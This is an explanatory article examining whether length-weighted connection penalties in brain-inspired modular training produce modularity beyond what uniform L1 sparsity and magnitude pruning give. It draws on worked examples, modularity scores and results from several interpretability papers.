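# Do distance-weighted weight penalties add anything beyond L1 sparsity and pruning?

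## Uniform L1, magnitude pruning and length-weighted penalties

A length-weighted penalty adds a term to an artificial neural network's training loss for each connection, equal to the connection's strength times its length. The designer sets these lengths by giving every neuron a position in space. The penalty is modelled on the brain, where a long nerve fibre uses more energy and volume than a short one. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, built a training method on this idea called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). The resulting networks look modular because they form visible clusters when drawn. The penalty pushes connections in general towards zero, which makes the network sparse, and pushes hardest on the long ones, which makes it local. Sparsity can produce modules even when neurons have no positions, so the clusters alone don't show whether sparsity or locality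 produced them.

### How a uniform L1 penalty removes weights

A feedforward network passes numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the task loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. In a fully connected network, every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, so two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them. Ordinary training does not specifically push any of these weights to zero.

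The uniform L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the task loss, where λ is the penalty strength. In *spred*, a paper on optimising L1 penalties, Ziyin and Wang (2022) plot the loss (w − c)² + |w| for a single weight w, where c is the value of w that minimises the task loss alone. The minimum is at w = 1 when c = 1.5, and at exactly zero when c = 0.5. Because |w| has the same slope however small w gets, the penalty can push a weight all the way to zero if the weight reduces the task loss only a little. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks with the weight, so the minimum of (w − c)² + w² is at c/2, which is zero only if c is zero.

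For a general λ, the solution in this example is c with its magnitude reduced by λ/2, stopping at zero. Weights for which c is smaller than λ/2 in magnitude become zero, and every other weight shrinks by λ/2, whether or not it was useful. Shrinking the remaining weights is one way a penalty can reduce accuracy.

This describes the minimum, which ordinary training doesn't quite reach. Because |w| has a kink at zero, gradient steps tend to overshoot zero instead of landing on it. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) makes this point about popular optimisers, including Adam, and replaces the plain step with soft thresholding, which moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to exactly zero if it would otherwise cross. When Ziyin and Wang ran gradient descent directly on an L1-penalised linear regression with a closed-form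 solution, it never reached a sparse solution.

Liu and colleagues also train with Adam. Their drawings include every weight, with line thickness proportional to the weight's size, and look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. So an "L1 network" in this debate has many tiny weights, and someone has to choose the threshold below which a weight counts as absent.

### Magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning sets to zero every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) presents the usual rationale, which is that a weight's size represents the strength of a synapse, so the smallest weights presumably contribute least to the prediction. This is only a heuristic, because a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a neuron that is rarely active.

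Pruning can happen once after training, or in rounds. The iterative method in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) ranks the weights by absolute value, removes a fixed fraction of those that remain, smallest first, resumes training from the surviving values, and repeats until the network reaches a target sparsity. Each round therefore removes fewer weights than the last. At 20% a round, a network with 100 weights loses 20, then 16, then about 13.

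The preprint of *Seeing Is Believing* uses one-shot magnitude pruning on a toy problem. Liu and colleagues sort all the weights and biases of a trained network by size, zero those below a threshold, and measure the test loss. Varying the threshold traces a trade-off frontier, the best accuracy reachable at each level of sparsity. Neither the uniform penalty nor the pruning threshold depends on a neuron's position, so the pair is a natural baseline for any method that does.

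### BIMT step by step

The method begins by laying the network out. In the version that Liu and colleagues published in the journal *Entropy*, neuron j in a layer of n neurons sits at horizontal position x = A·j/n, so that each layer spreads evenly over a width A, and successive layers lie a vertical distance y∗ apart. The length of a connection is its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance:

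d = |x₁ − x₂| + y∗

(The preprint prints this with an extra factor A in front of the horizontal term. Since x already runs up to A, that would apply the width twice.) Training then minimises

loss = task loss + λ · ( Σ d·|w| + Σ y∗·|b| )

where the first sum runs over all weights and the second over all biases b. Multiplying out d shows what is in the first sum:

Σ d·|w| = y∗ · Σ |w| + Σ |x₁ − x₂|·|w|

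The first term on the right is a uniform L1 penalty, and only the second term depends on the coordinates. A length-weighted penalty therefore always contains the uniform one and adds a penalty for horizontal distance. The added penalty is justified only if it improves on uniform L1 alone.

For networks that learn symbolic formulas, the authors set A = 2 and y∗ = 0.1. The penalty per unit of weight is then 0.1 for a connection running straight up and nearly 2.1 for one that spans the whole layer, about 21 times as much. For modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59), they set y∗ = 0.5, which lowers the ratio to about 5. In the one-weight example above, the cut-off for survival changes from λ/2 to λd/2, so a long connection stays only if it helps the task much more than a short one would have to.

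Gradient descent on this loss has a weakness. A network may settle early into a solution that works well but runs through long connections, and small changes to the weights offer no cheap way out, because moving a function from one neuron to another means dismantling it in one place and rebuilding it elsewhere. BIMT therefore adds a swap step, which exchanges two neurons in the same layer along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The step works as follows:

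1. Every S training steps, give each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. In each layer, pick the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. For each of these, compute how much the total Σ d·|w| would change if it traded places with each other neuron in its layer.
4. Carry out the trade that lowers the total most, if any trade lowers it.

Trying every ordering of a layer is infeasible, so the search is restricted to k neurons. The formula networks use k = 6 and S = 200 over 20,000 training steps, or about 100 rounds of swapping. λ rises from 0.001 to 0.01 for the middle 10,000 steps, then returns to 0.001. Inputs and outputs can also be reordered unless their order carries meaning, as it does for image pixels.

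### Taking the method apart

Liu and colleagues summarise BIMT as "L1 + Local + Swap" and describe two settings that each remove one component. Setting A = 0 removes locality by putting all the neurons of a layer at the same horizontal position. Letting S go to infinity removes the swaps. Because locality and swaps can each be on or off, there are four ways to train the same network.

| Arm | Penalty in the loss | Swaps |
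|---|---|---|
| L1 | uniform | none |
| L1 + local | length-weighted | none |
| L1 + swap | uniform | yes, chosen by length |
| L1 + local + swap (BIMT) | length-weighted | yes, chosen by length |

The L1 + swap arm makes sense only if the positions are still used to choose swaps while the loss ignores them. If A were zero there, every connection would have the same length y∗, and no swap could shorten anything. The caption to the comparison fits this reading, since it includes L1 + swap among the arms that encourage locality.

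Setting A = 0 while leaving λ and y∗ unchanged removes the distance weighting, but it also makes the whole penalty much weaker. With the formula settings, two neurons picked at random from adjacent layers are about 0.67 apart horizontally on average, so the length-weighted penalty averages 0.77 per unit of weight, compared with 0.1 for the uniform one. At equal λ, uniform L1 is therefore about an eighth as strong. A fair test of locality has to match the two arms on the sparsity they reach rather than on λ.

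The authors ran the four arms, plus an unpenalised network, on a small regression problem, computing x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. This is a sensible choice because both outputs need the same two products, which share no inputs, so there is an obvious pair of modules to find. Judging by eye, they found the network with both additions the most interpretable. Nainani (2024) later reused all five training regimes in a study of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Rerunning the original comparison would take some work, because the authors' code repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)* by KindXiaoming, lists a notebook for each of the paper's main applications but none for this one.

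### Permutation symmetry

Uniform L1 doesn't favor any ordering of a layer's hidden neurons, because reordering them changes neither the network's function nor its penalty. Because of this permutation symmetry, the penalty must depend on the neurons' coordinates to favor a tidy layout.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe this permutation symmetry for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a permutation matrix that shuffles the hidden neurons. If W₁ becomes PW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂P⁻¹, each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and the output is W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x). The key step, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out, is that σ applies the same function to each neuron separately, so shuffling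 before σ gives the same result as shuffling after it. P⁻¹ and P then cancel, leaving the function unchanged. The sum of absolute weights is also unchanged, since the same numbers appear in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and the loss with a uniform penalty is identical for all of them.

Nothing in ordinary training therefore rewards putting similar neurons side by side. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that applies BIMT to recurrent networks, draws this conclusion about anatomical modularity, which means that neurons with similar functions lie close together in the assigned space. Functional modularity means that groups of neurons or weights serve particular subtasks, wherever they lie, so a network with shuffled neurons can still be highly modular in this sense.

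The added penalty on horizontal distance breaks the symmetry, because reordering the neurons now changes the total penalty. The loss in the L1 + swap arm is still symmetric, so swaps don't affect gradient descent. Training should continue exactly as in the L1 arm, but with the neurons relabelled, provided that the optimiser's running averages move with them. In principle, the L1 + swap arm therefore produces the plain L1 network in a neater order.

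### The modularity score

A drawing can mislead, so Liu and colleagues also report a number, Newman's modularity score Q. To compute it, treat the network as a graph whose edges carry the absolute weights, and divide the neurons into groups. Then

Q = Σ over groups [ w_in / m − ( s / 2m )² ]

Here m is the total weight of all connections, w_in is the total weight of connections inside the group, and s is the sum, over neurons in the group, of each neuron's total connection weight. The first term is the share of weight inside the group. The second is the share expected by chance if every neuron kept its total weight but connected without regard to groups. Q is zero when the grouping does no better than chance and approaches 1 when a network splits into many separate pieces of similar size. Because Q depends on the grouping, software searches for a grouping that makes it large.

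The formula for Q doesn't include neuron positions, so rearranging neurons can't raise Q. If a length-weighted penalty gives a higher Q than a uniform one, the weights themselves must differ.

### The same network drawn twice

This example covers only the connections between two adjacent layers, each with four neurons at horizontal positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. These connections form two separate modules. Each module joins two lower neurons to two upper neurons through all four possible connections, each of weight 1.

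Each module has two vertical connections, which cover no horizontal distance, and two crossing connections. If the modules are interleaved, with one at positions 0 and 2 in both layers and the other at 1 and 3, each crossing connection covers a distance of 2, so the total is 4 per module and 8 in all. If the modules are side by side, with one at positions 0 and 1 and the other at 2 and 3, each crossing connection covers a distance of 1, and the total for both modules falls to 4.

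| | Interleaved | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Function | same | same |
| Sum of absolute weights | 8 | 8 |
| Horizontal wiring | 8 | 4 |
| Length-weighted penalty at y∗ = 1, before λ | 16 | 12 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the formula for Q, the total weight m is 8. Each module contains 4 of that total, and its four neurons have two connections each, so s is 8. Each module therefore contributes 4/8 − (8/16)² = 0.25 to Q in both drawings. The functional modules are equally present in both, but only the second drawing shows anatomical modularity.

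The swap step can't get from one drawing to the other, because it accepts only swaps that shorten the horizontal wiring. Exchanging the neurons at positions 1 and 2 in the upper layer leaves the total at 8, and the saving appears only after the same exchange in the lower layer. Every other single swap leaves the total at 8 or raises it. Trained weights are rarely all equal, and a small difference could make one of these swaps shorten the wiring. But the example illustrates a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge: swapping one layer at a time can't fix problems that involve several layers.

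In the interleaved drawing with y∗ = 1, the penalty per unit of weight is 3 for a crossing connection and 1 for a vertical one, so it pushes the crossing weights toward zero three times as hard. If the task doesn't need the four crossing weights and they all go to zero, the network becomes four isolated pairs of neurons, with half the weights, a different function, and a Q of 0.75. Length weighting determines which connections are removed here, but a uniform penalty or a pruning threshold that happened to remove the same four weights would produce the same Q.

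The case is consistent with three views of what BIMT does. The first is that sparsity produces the modules, so any method that removes enough weights would leave much the same ones. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) supports this view, since it found modular structure in pruned networks that had no coordinates. The second is that length weighting changes the learned network, because it keeps different connections than a uniform penalty would at the same sparsity. The third is that coordinates only arrange the network, putting related neurons next to each other without changing its function or the modules that L1 produced.

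## The case that sparsity produces most of the modularity

If sparsity produces the modules, a designer could train with a uniform L1 penalty and prune the small weights, without assigning coordinates to neurons. The best evidence for this is that L1 alone produces most of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' modularity scores on half of their tasks. They added the distance term because they thought L1 fell short, and they call the plain L1 network in their small regression comparison "neither modular nor optimally sparse".

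Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) come closest to arguing this view outright in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, where they claim that sparsity drives modularity in networks without coordinates. But they did not test a distance term, so their work offers evidence about whether distance is dispensable, rather than an argument that it is. The same is true of the research on neural noise, weight-sparse transformers and pruned networks, which had other aims.

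### How much of the rise L1 already reaches

Liu and colleagues measured Q on eight tasks under three training regimes (no penalty, uniform L1 and full BIMT), averaging over five random seeds. The last column below gives L1's increase in Q over no penalty as a percentage of BIMT's. On the first task, L1 raises Q by 0.305 and BIMT by 0.374, so L1's increase is 82% of BIMT's.

| Task | Q, no penalty | Q, L1 | Q, BIMT | Share of the rise reached by L1 |
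|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 82% |
| Formulas with shared features | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | 78% |
| Formula computed in stages | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 74% |
| Modular addition | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Permutation group (combining reorderings of four objects) | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 48% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 16% |
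| Two moons (sorting points into two crescents) | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | none |
| In-context regression (inferring a slope from one example) | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | none |

This supports the view that sparsity produces most of the modularity on the three formula tasks and modular addition. On the permutation group, L1 produces about half of the increase in modularity. It produces little or none on the other three tasks, which include the image task and the only one that uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

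The gaps between BIMT and L1 tend to be clearest on the tasks where L1 falls short. On the first formula task, BIMT beats L1 by 0.069, with a reported spread of ±0.042 on each score, which is only suggestive with five seeds. The gap is 0.263 on the permutation group, with spreads of ±0.031 and ±0.043, and 0.139 on MNIST, with spreads of ±0.008 and ±0.021. On two moons, the exception, BIMT itself gains only 0.047, about the size of the spreads, so L1's share of that gain means little.

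Sparsity could also account for some of the remainder. If Liu and colleagues set A = 0 for the L1 arm and kept the same λ, the L1 penalty was weaker, so the shares understate how much modularity L1 can produce. Q also tends to rise as a graph gets sparser, even a random one, so if the BIMT networks were sparser, part of the remaining gap is due to sparsity too. Liu and colleagues write that further studies will need a "careful disentanglement of network sparsity and modularity".

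The table also doesn't show that length weighting alone produces the remainder, because BIMT differs from L1 in both its length weighting and its swaps, and no arm uses length weighting without swaps. The swaps can affect Q indirectly by changing which weights the length-weighted penalty shrinks afterwards.

### Specialised weights in networks without coordinates

Q measures how modular the wiring is, but not what each part computes. The case for sparsity would be stronger if L1 also produced functional modularity, which Shi and colleagues set out to test.

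They trained one network on five arithmetic rules at once. Its inputs are two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and its outputs are the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule has its own outputs, but all five share three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The neurons have no positions, and the design doesn't assign them to particular rules.

The penalty is a non-uniform form of L1. It adds up the mean absolute weight of each matrix, so it penalizes a weight in a small matrix more heavily than a weight in a large one. The rate for each of the 4,200 weights from the inputs is about 21 times the rate for each of the 90,000 weights between two hidden layers. Within a matrix, every weight has the same rate.

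To find out which weights serve which rule, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero by itself and recorded the mean squared change in each rule's output. For each rule, they selected the top quarter of the weights in each matrix and discarded any with a negligible effect. They then scored how specialised the selected weights were. Let p_r be the share of a weight's effect that falls on rule r, after scaling for the size of each rule's output. With five rules, the weight's score is

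z = ( Σ p_r² − 1/5 ) / ( 1 − 1/5 )

The value of z is 0 for a weight that affects all five rules equally, 0.375 for one that affects two rules equally, and 1 for one that affects a single rule. The specialisation score M is the average of z over the selected weights, with influential weights counting for more.

Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of several penalty strengths. (In this experiment, they report strength as five times the training coefficient, so a strength of 5 means a coefficient of 1.) Without a penalty, the median M in the deepest of the three hidden-layer matrices was 0.277 after 5,000 passes through the training data. It was 0.481 at strength 1, 0.883 at strength 5 and 0.874 at strength 10. So most of the increase occurs by strength 5, and doubling the penalty to 10 adds nothing.

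The specialisation also builds up during training. At strength 5, the median M in the deepest matrix rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes to 0.883 at the end of training, while M in the unpenalised networks rose only modestly over the same period. Longer training therefore doesn't produce the effect without the penalty.

Shrinking the weights doesn't seem to be enough either. At strength 5, networks trained with a squared (L2) penalty, which only shrinks weights, scored lower on M in the deeper matrices than networks trained with L1. They also needed more weights for each rule, and those weights preserved the rule less well. A penalty on the square root of each weight's size, which does produce zeros, behaved much like L1.

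A high M doesn't guarantee that the selected weights can perform the rule together, so Shi and colleagues kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the rest to zero. Without a penalty, the selection contained nearly a quarter of all the weights yet only partly preserved the rule. With a penalty of strength 5, a much smaller selection came close to the full network's accuracy on its own rule and did worse on the other rules. This selective preservation also appeared in networks trained on logical rules, in networks that read pairs of digit images, and in a small transformer.

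Feeding the addition subnetwork's output into the multiplication subnetwork computes a(a + b). At L1 penalty strengths of 5 and 10, this combined network matched or beat the full network's accuracy on that rule without retraining. Recombination also worked without the penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger. At least in this test, L1 made the reusable parts more compact, but they already existed in some form without it.

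This is good evidence that a penalty without coordinates can produce functional modularity, with two reservations. First, M doesn't measure the same thing as Q, because M would count a weight that serves a single rule as fully specialised even if it sits among weights that serve other rules. Second, the specialisation appears mostly near the outputs, which the designers had already separated by rule. The first matrix specialised comparatively little, even though each of its weights is penalised the most.

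### Why an L1 penalty could separate tasks

Shi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, which they call a support-recovery argument. It replaces the network with a linear model. Each task's target is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and only a few features have nonzero weights. Those features are the task's support. L1-penalised training then minimises

(1/2n) ‖Y − XB‖² + λ Σ |B|

where n is the number of samples, X holds the features, Y holds the targets, and B holds the weights, with one column per task. Both terms are sums over tasks, so each task can be solved separately.

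The argument then asks when an unused feature keeps a weight of exactly zero:

1. The L1 penalty shrinks the useful weights a little, which leaves an error that resembles the useful features.
2. An unused feature that correlates with the useful ones could reduce this error, so the task loss pulls its weight away from zero.
3. The weight stays at zero if this pull is no stronger than λ.

If the useful features are uncorrelated with each other, L1 is guaranteed to keep an unused feature's weight at zero only when a simple sum is small enough. The sum adds the unused feature's correlations with each useful feature, with the sign flipped wherever the useful weight is negative. Noise aside, the total has to stay between −1 and 1. With four useful features that have positive weights, and a correlation of 0.2 with each, the total is 0.8 and the unused weight stays at zero. With a correlation of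 0.3, the total is 1.2 and the guarantee fails. The proof also needs the useful weights to be large enough to stay nonzero after shrinkage, and the noise to be small compared with λ. If all of these conditions hold, L1 finds exactly the right support for each task.

Under a squared penalty, unused features keep small nonzero weights, so the supports overlap, which fits the poor L2 results. The argument could also explain why specialisation grows with depth, since early layers may contain features that several tasks share, and later layers may make the features easier to tell apart.

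Applying this result to a real network requires another assumption, that each weight's contribution to the output is roughly additive near the trained solution. Zeroing one weight then measures its contribution, and a threshold can separate the useful weights from the rest. Shi and colleagues present the result as a theorem about the simplified model. They note that removing many weights at once can break the approximation, and that selecting the top quarter doesn't guarantee that the threshold is in the right place.

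Recovering the correct supports doesn't always produce separate modules. If two tasks use the same features, L1 will correctly recover two overlapping supports, and the network won't divide between them. The argument explains how L1 can reveal a division that the tasks already have. It matters for the question about coordinates because it doesn't depend on the features' positions, so relabelling the features leaves every step unchanged.

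### Modules from noise, where L1 does badly

Networks can also become modular without L1 or neuron coordinates. A biological neuron's firing becomes more variable as it fires faster, and Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested the effect of this kind of noise in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to apply four separate functions to four separate inputs. The network mixed the inputs together when they added noise of constant size to the neurons, but divided into four channels, one per input, when the noise grew with each neuron's activity.

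They then derived a penalty that has the same effect without noise. It sums, over all connections, the squared weight times the squared activity of the sending neuron. This penalty also produced four channels in the deep network. Neither the noise nor the penalty uses distance, so geometry isn't necessary for modular wiring.

But the same paper also has evidence against L1 being enough. Qian and colleagues trained a shallow linear network, with 32 hidden neurons, to copy four inputs to four outputs. They report that L1 gave sparse connections but no modules. A mixed penalty, which multiplies the absolute weights coming into each neuron by the squared weights leaving it, divided the hidden neurons cleanly by input. In the deep network, L1 made the connections so sparse that the paper's measure of modularity became unstable.

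I would count that as only a partial defeat for L1, because the measure matters here.

Copying an input through k hidden neurons with equal weights takes a total absolute weight of 2√k, which is lowest when k is 1. The L1 penalty on the copying task is therefore lowest with four separate chains of one hidden neuron each, which leaves 28 neurons idle. Newman's Q for that network is 0.75, which is high. Qian and colleagues instead look for groups of hidden neurons that share the same inputs, and an idle neuron belongs to no group. Their measure also rescales each neuron's incoming weights to a fixed total size, which amplifies whatever tiny weights remain in a nearly idle neuron. The unstable result in the deep network may reflect the measure more than the wiring. Their trained L1 networks may also have stopped well short of the lowest-penalty solution, and without a Q for them it is unclear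 how modular they were.

### Small circuits in sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the largest coordinate-free networks in this literature, which are transformers trained on Python code. They applied magnitude pruning throughout training by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

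They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task to a set standard. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

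But a small circuit isn't necessarily a separate module. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Six components of a more complex circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size, not Q, and these counts are no reason to expect a high Q. They also limited active neurons to about one in four at any time, so weight sparsity wasn't the only difference from an ordinary model.

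*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role of their own, far more than in dense models. This is what someone would hope for from functional modularity, and it didn't require giving the neurons a spatial layout. The result leaves open whether the weights form groups.

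### L1 and pruning on image classifiers

The idea that a cost on connections produces modules predates this work. Liu and colleagues trace their distance term to evolutionary experiments on tiny networks, including those in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013). In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues cite the same paper as a reason to study pruning, because pressure to minimise connections plausibly causes modularity in biology. A connection cost can depend on the length of connections or only on their number, and only an experiment using the second kind would support dropping the coordinates that a distance penalty needs.

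Filan and colleagues provide the most direct test of L1 plus pruning, and their result counts against the sparsity view. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, then pruned 90% of the weights. To measure clusterability, they divided each network into 12 groups and summed the share of each group's connection weight that goes to other groups, so a lower total means the groups are more separate.

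They also ran a control that is missing from Liu and colleagues' table. For each trained network, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the shuffled copies. The copies have the same number and sizes of weights as the original, so if the trained network has cleaner groups, its sparsity alone can't be the reason. The control separates the claim that a sparse network scores higher simply because it has fewer weights from the claim that learning under pressure to be sparse arranges the remaining weights into modules.

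Pruning did make the groups cleaner in absolute terms. L1 did too, but only before pruning, and it made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. L1 with pruning, the baseline that is supposed to make coordinates unnecessary, was the only combination that did not end up more clusterable than the untrained network. Filan and colleagues tried only one L1 strength, so a stronger penalty might have done better, but the result agrees with the small L1 gain on MNIST in Liu and colleagues' table.

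Pruning without L1 has a better record, but its effect on modularity depends heavily on the task. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. Every pruned Fashion-MNIST network had cleaner groups than all of its copies, as did two-thirds of the MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one of the ten networks did, and five were worse than all of their copies.

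Filan and colleagues also showed that training can encourage modules directly. How easily a graph splits into groups depends on certain eigenvalues of a matrix built from its connection weights, and they added those eigenvalues to the training loss. Ten small networks trained this way had more clearly separated groups than ten ordinary ones, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, with little loss of accuracy. This method needs no coordinates either, so it is evidence that modularity doesn't require geometry. It doesn't show that L1 is enough, because it adds a pressure towards modules on top of sparsity.

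### What a distance term could still add

One objection to this evidence is that sparsity can produce some modularity while distance adds more. Shi, Qian, Gao and Filan each compared only networks without a distance term, so they couldn't have detected a further gain from distance, however large the effects they found.

Shi and colleagues' experiment leaves little room for a further gain from distance weighting in the deepest matrix, where M reached 0.883 out of a possible 1, but more in the second matrix, where M levelled off at intermediate values. Liu and colleagues' table shows a further gain, at least on the permutation group and MNIST. To defend the sparsity view, one has to argue that this gain would disappear if the L1 networks were equally sparse, which is possible but needs its own test.

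The support-recovery argument also suggests how distance could matter. Suppose each weight's penalty is λd instead of λ, where d is the connection's length, and a useful feature is correlated with an unused one. Under uniform L1 and without noise, the unused feature's weight stays at zero for any correlation below 1. Under the length-weighted penalty, it stays at zero only if the correlation is below the unused connection's length divided by the useful one's. With BIMT's settings for formulas, lengths run from 0.1 to nearly 2.1, so if the useful feature is at the far end of the layer and the unused one is directly below, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough to bring in the wrong feature. If the positions are reversed, the length weighting protects the useful feature. The coordinates can therefore change which weights survive, and the swap step matters because it can move the useful feature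 closer.

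## The case that length weighting changes which network is learned

Liu and colleagues added the distance term to change which solutions training finds. A uniform penalty is equal for any two networks with the same total absolute weight, while a length-weighted penalty is lower for the one with more of its weight on shorter connections. If they are right, training ends with a different set of connections, which could not be reproduced by rearranging the neurons of an L1 network. They argue this mostly by analogy with the brain, but the penalty's formula allows a more exact argument.

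### How length changes the cut-off for a weight

Statisticians call L1-penalised regression the lasso. A length-weighted penalty is a lasso in which each weight has its own cut-off. In the earlier one-weight example, if the task loss is half the squared error (which turns the cut-off of λd/2 into λd), training minimises

½(w − c)² + λd|w|

Suppose c is positive. For positive w, the slope of this loss is w − c + λd. If c is larger than λd, the slope is zero at w = c − λd, so the penalty shrinks the weight by λd. If c is smaller than λd, the slope is positive for every positive w, so the minimum is at w = 0. The same holds for negative c with the signs reversed.

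With BIMT's layout for formulas (A = 2 and y∗ = 0.1), lengths range from 0.1 to about 2.1, with a mean of 0.767. The table uses λ = 0.1 to make the differences easy to see, though this is ten times the highest strength in the formula experiments.

| Penalty | Amount of shrinkage | Weight if c = 0.15 | Weight if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted, length 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Uniform, at the mean length of 0.767 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0 |
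| Length-weighted, length 2.1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform penalty keeps the larger weight and removes the smaller one, regardless of connection length. The length-weighted penalty removes the larger weight if its connection is longer than 1.5 and keeps the smaller one if its connection is shorter than 0.5. Between two wide layers, about 9% of connections are longer than 1.5 and about 36% are shorter than 0.5.

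Under this formula, whether a connection survives depends partly on its length, not only on how much it helps the task. This is an inference from the formula, and Liu and colleagues did not measure it.

The other consequence depends on whether the neuron swaps make the useful connections short. If they do, the weights of those connections shrink less than under uniform L1 of the same average strength. In the table, the larger weight shrinks from 0.15 to 0.14 at the shortest length, but to about half its original value under the uniform penalty. The penalty on unused connections that now span the layer is stronger than before. So a length-weighted penalty could, in principle, remove as many weights as uniform L1 while distorting the useful ones less.

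### Why rearranging an L1 network isn't enough

Except in a special case, BIMT can't end up with exactly the L1 network in a neater order. At the end of training with a uniform penalty, the slope of the task loss has the same size for every surviving weight, because it has to balance the same penalty. With a length-weighted penalty, the slope must have a size of λd, which is larger for longer connections. An L1 network could meet this condition only if some ordering of its neurons gave every surviving connection the same length.

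The weights therefore almost always differ, but perhaps only slightly, and both penalties could keep the same connections. A stronger claim is that length weighting favors some wiring patterns over others, even when they are equally sparse.

If the swap step always found the best possible ordering, the penalty would depend on the shortest wiring that any ordering allows. No relabelling can change this length, so it is a property of the network itself.

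Two networks each have two layers of four neurons, joined by eight connections of weight 1, with two connections at each neuron. In one network the connections form two separate modules of four neurons, as in the earlier example, and in the other they form a single loop through all eight neurons.

| | Two modules | One loop |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 8 | 8 |
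| Shortest horizontal wiring on a line | 4 | 6 |
| Highest Q | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The loop needs more wiring because it has to reach from one end of the line to the other and back, so it crosses each of the three gaps between neighbouring positions at least twice. The two modules, placed side by side, need no connection across the middle gap.

These networks have the same uniform penalty and the same number of weights, but the length-weighted penalty is 2λ lower for the two modules. If both networks fit the task equally well, the modular one therefore has the lower total loss. The loop is still the better solution if it lowers the task loss by more than 2λ. This is the best theoretical argument for a distance term, because the term favors modules even when sparsity and total weight are equal.

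Real training only approximates this, because gradient descent and occasional swaps don't search every network and every ordering.

### How swaps interact with the penalty

Gradient descent has difficulty moving a function from one neuron to another, as a small example shows. Suppose a linear network has to copy an input to an output through one of two hidden neurons. The input, the output and one hidden neuron are at the left end of their layers, and the other hidden neuron is at the right end. Each connection through the near neuron has length 0.1, and each connection through the far one has length 2.1. The task loss is half the squared difference between 1 and the network's gain (its output divided by its input).

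Suppose the far neuron does the copying and the near one is idle. With λ = 0.01, the two active weights settle at about 0.989 each, giving a gain of 0.979 and a penalty of about 0.042. Copying through the near neuron would incur a penalty of only 0.002, so moving the function there would make the total loss much lower.

But the near neuron's incoming and outgoing weights each affect the output only through the other. If both are zero, changing either one alone does nothing for the task and raises the penalty. If they are equal and nonzero, they grow only if they are larger than the active weights multiplied by the ratio of the short length to the long one. The lengths are 0.1 and 2.1, so the idle weights have to be above about 0.047. Below that, the penalty shrinks them to zero and the long connections stay. The ratio doesn't depend on λ, so lowering the penalty later doesn't help.

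Under a uniform penalty, the idle weights could grow only if they were already larger than the active ones. Length weighting makes it much easier for a well-placed neuron to take over early in training, when most weights are still sizeable. This may be why a distance term can have some effect without swaps. Later, gradient descent is unlikely to move the function to another neuron.

Swapping the two neurons cuts the penalty from 0.042 to 0.002 without changing the function the network computes. The active weights are then penalized much less, so they grow during gradient descent, and the gain rises from 0.979 to 0.999. Under a uniform penalty at the mean length, the gain would stay at about 0.992 with or without swaps. A swap in BIMT can therefore affect what the network learns afterwards.

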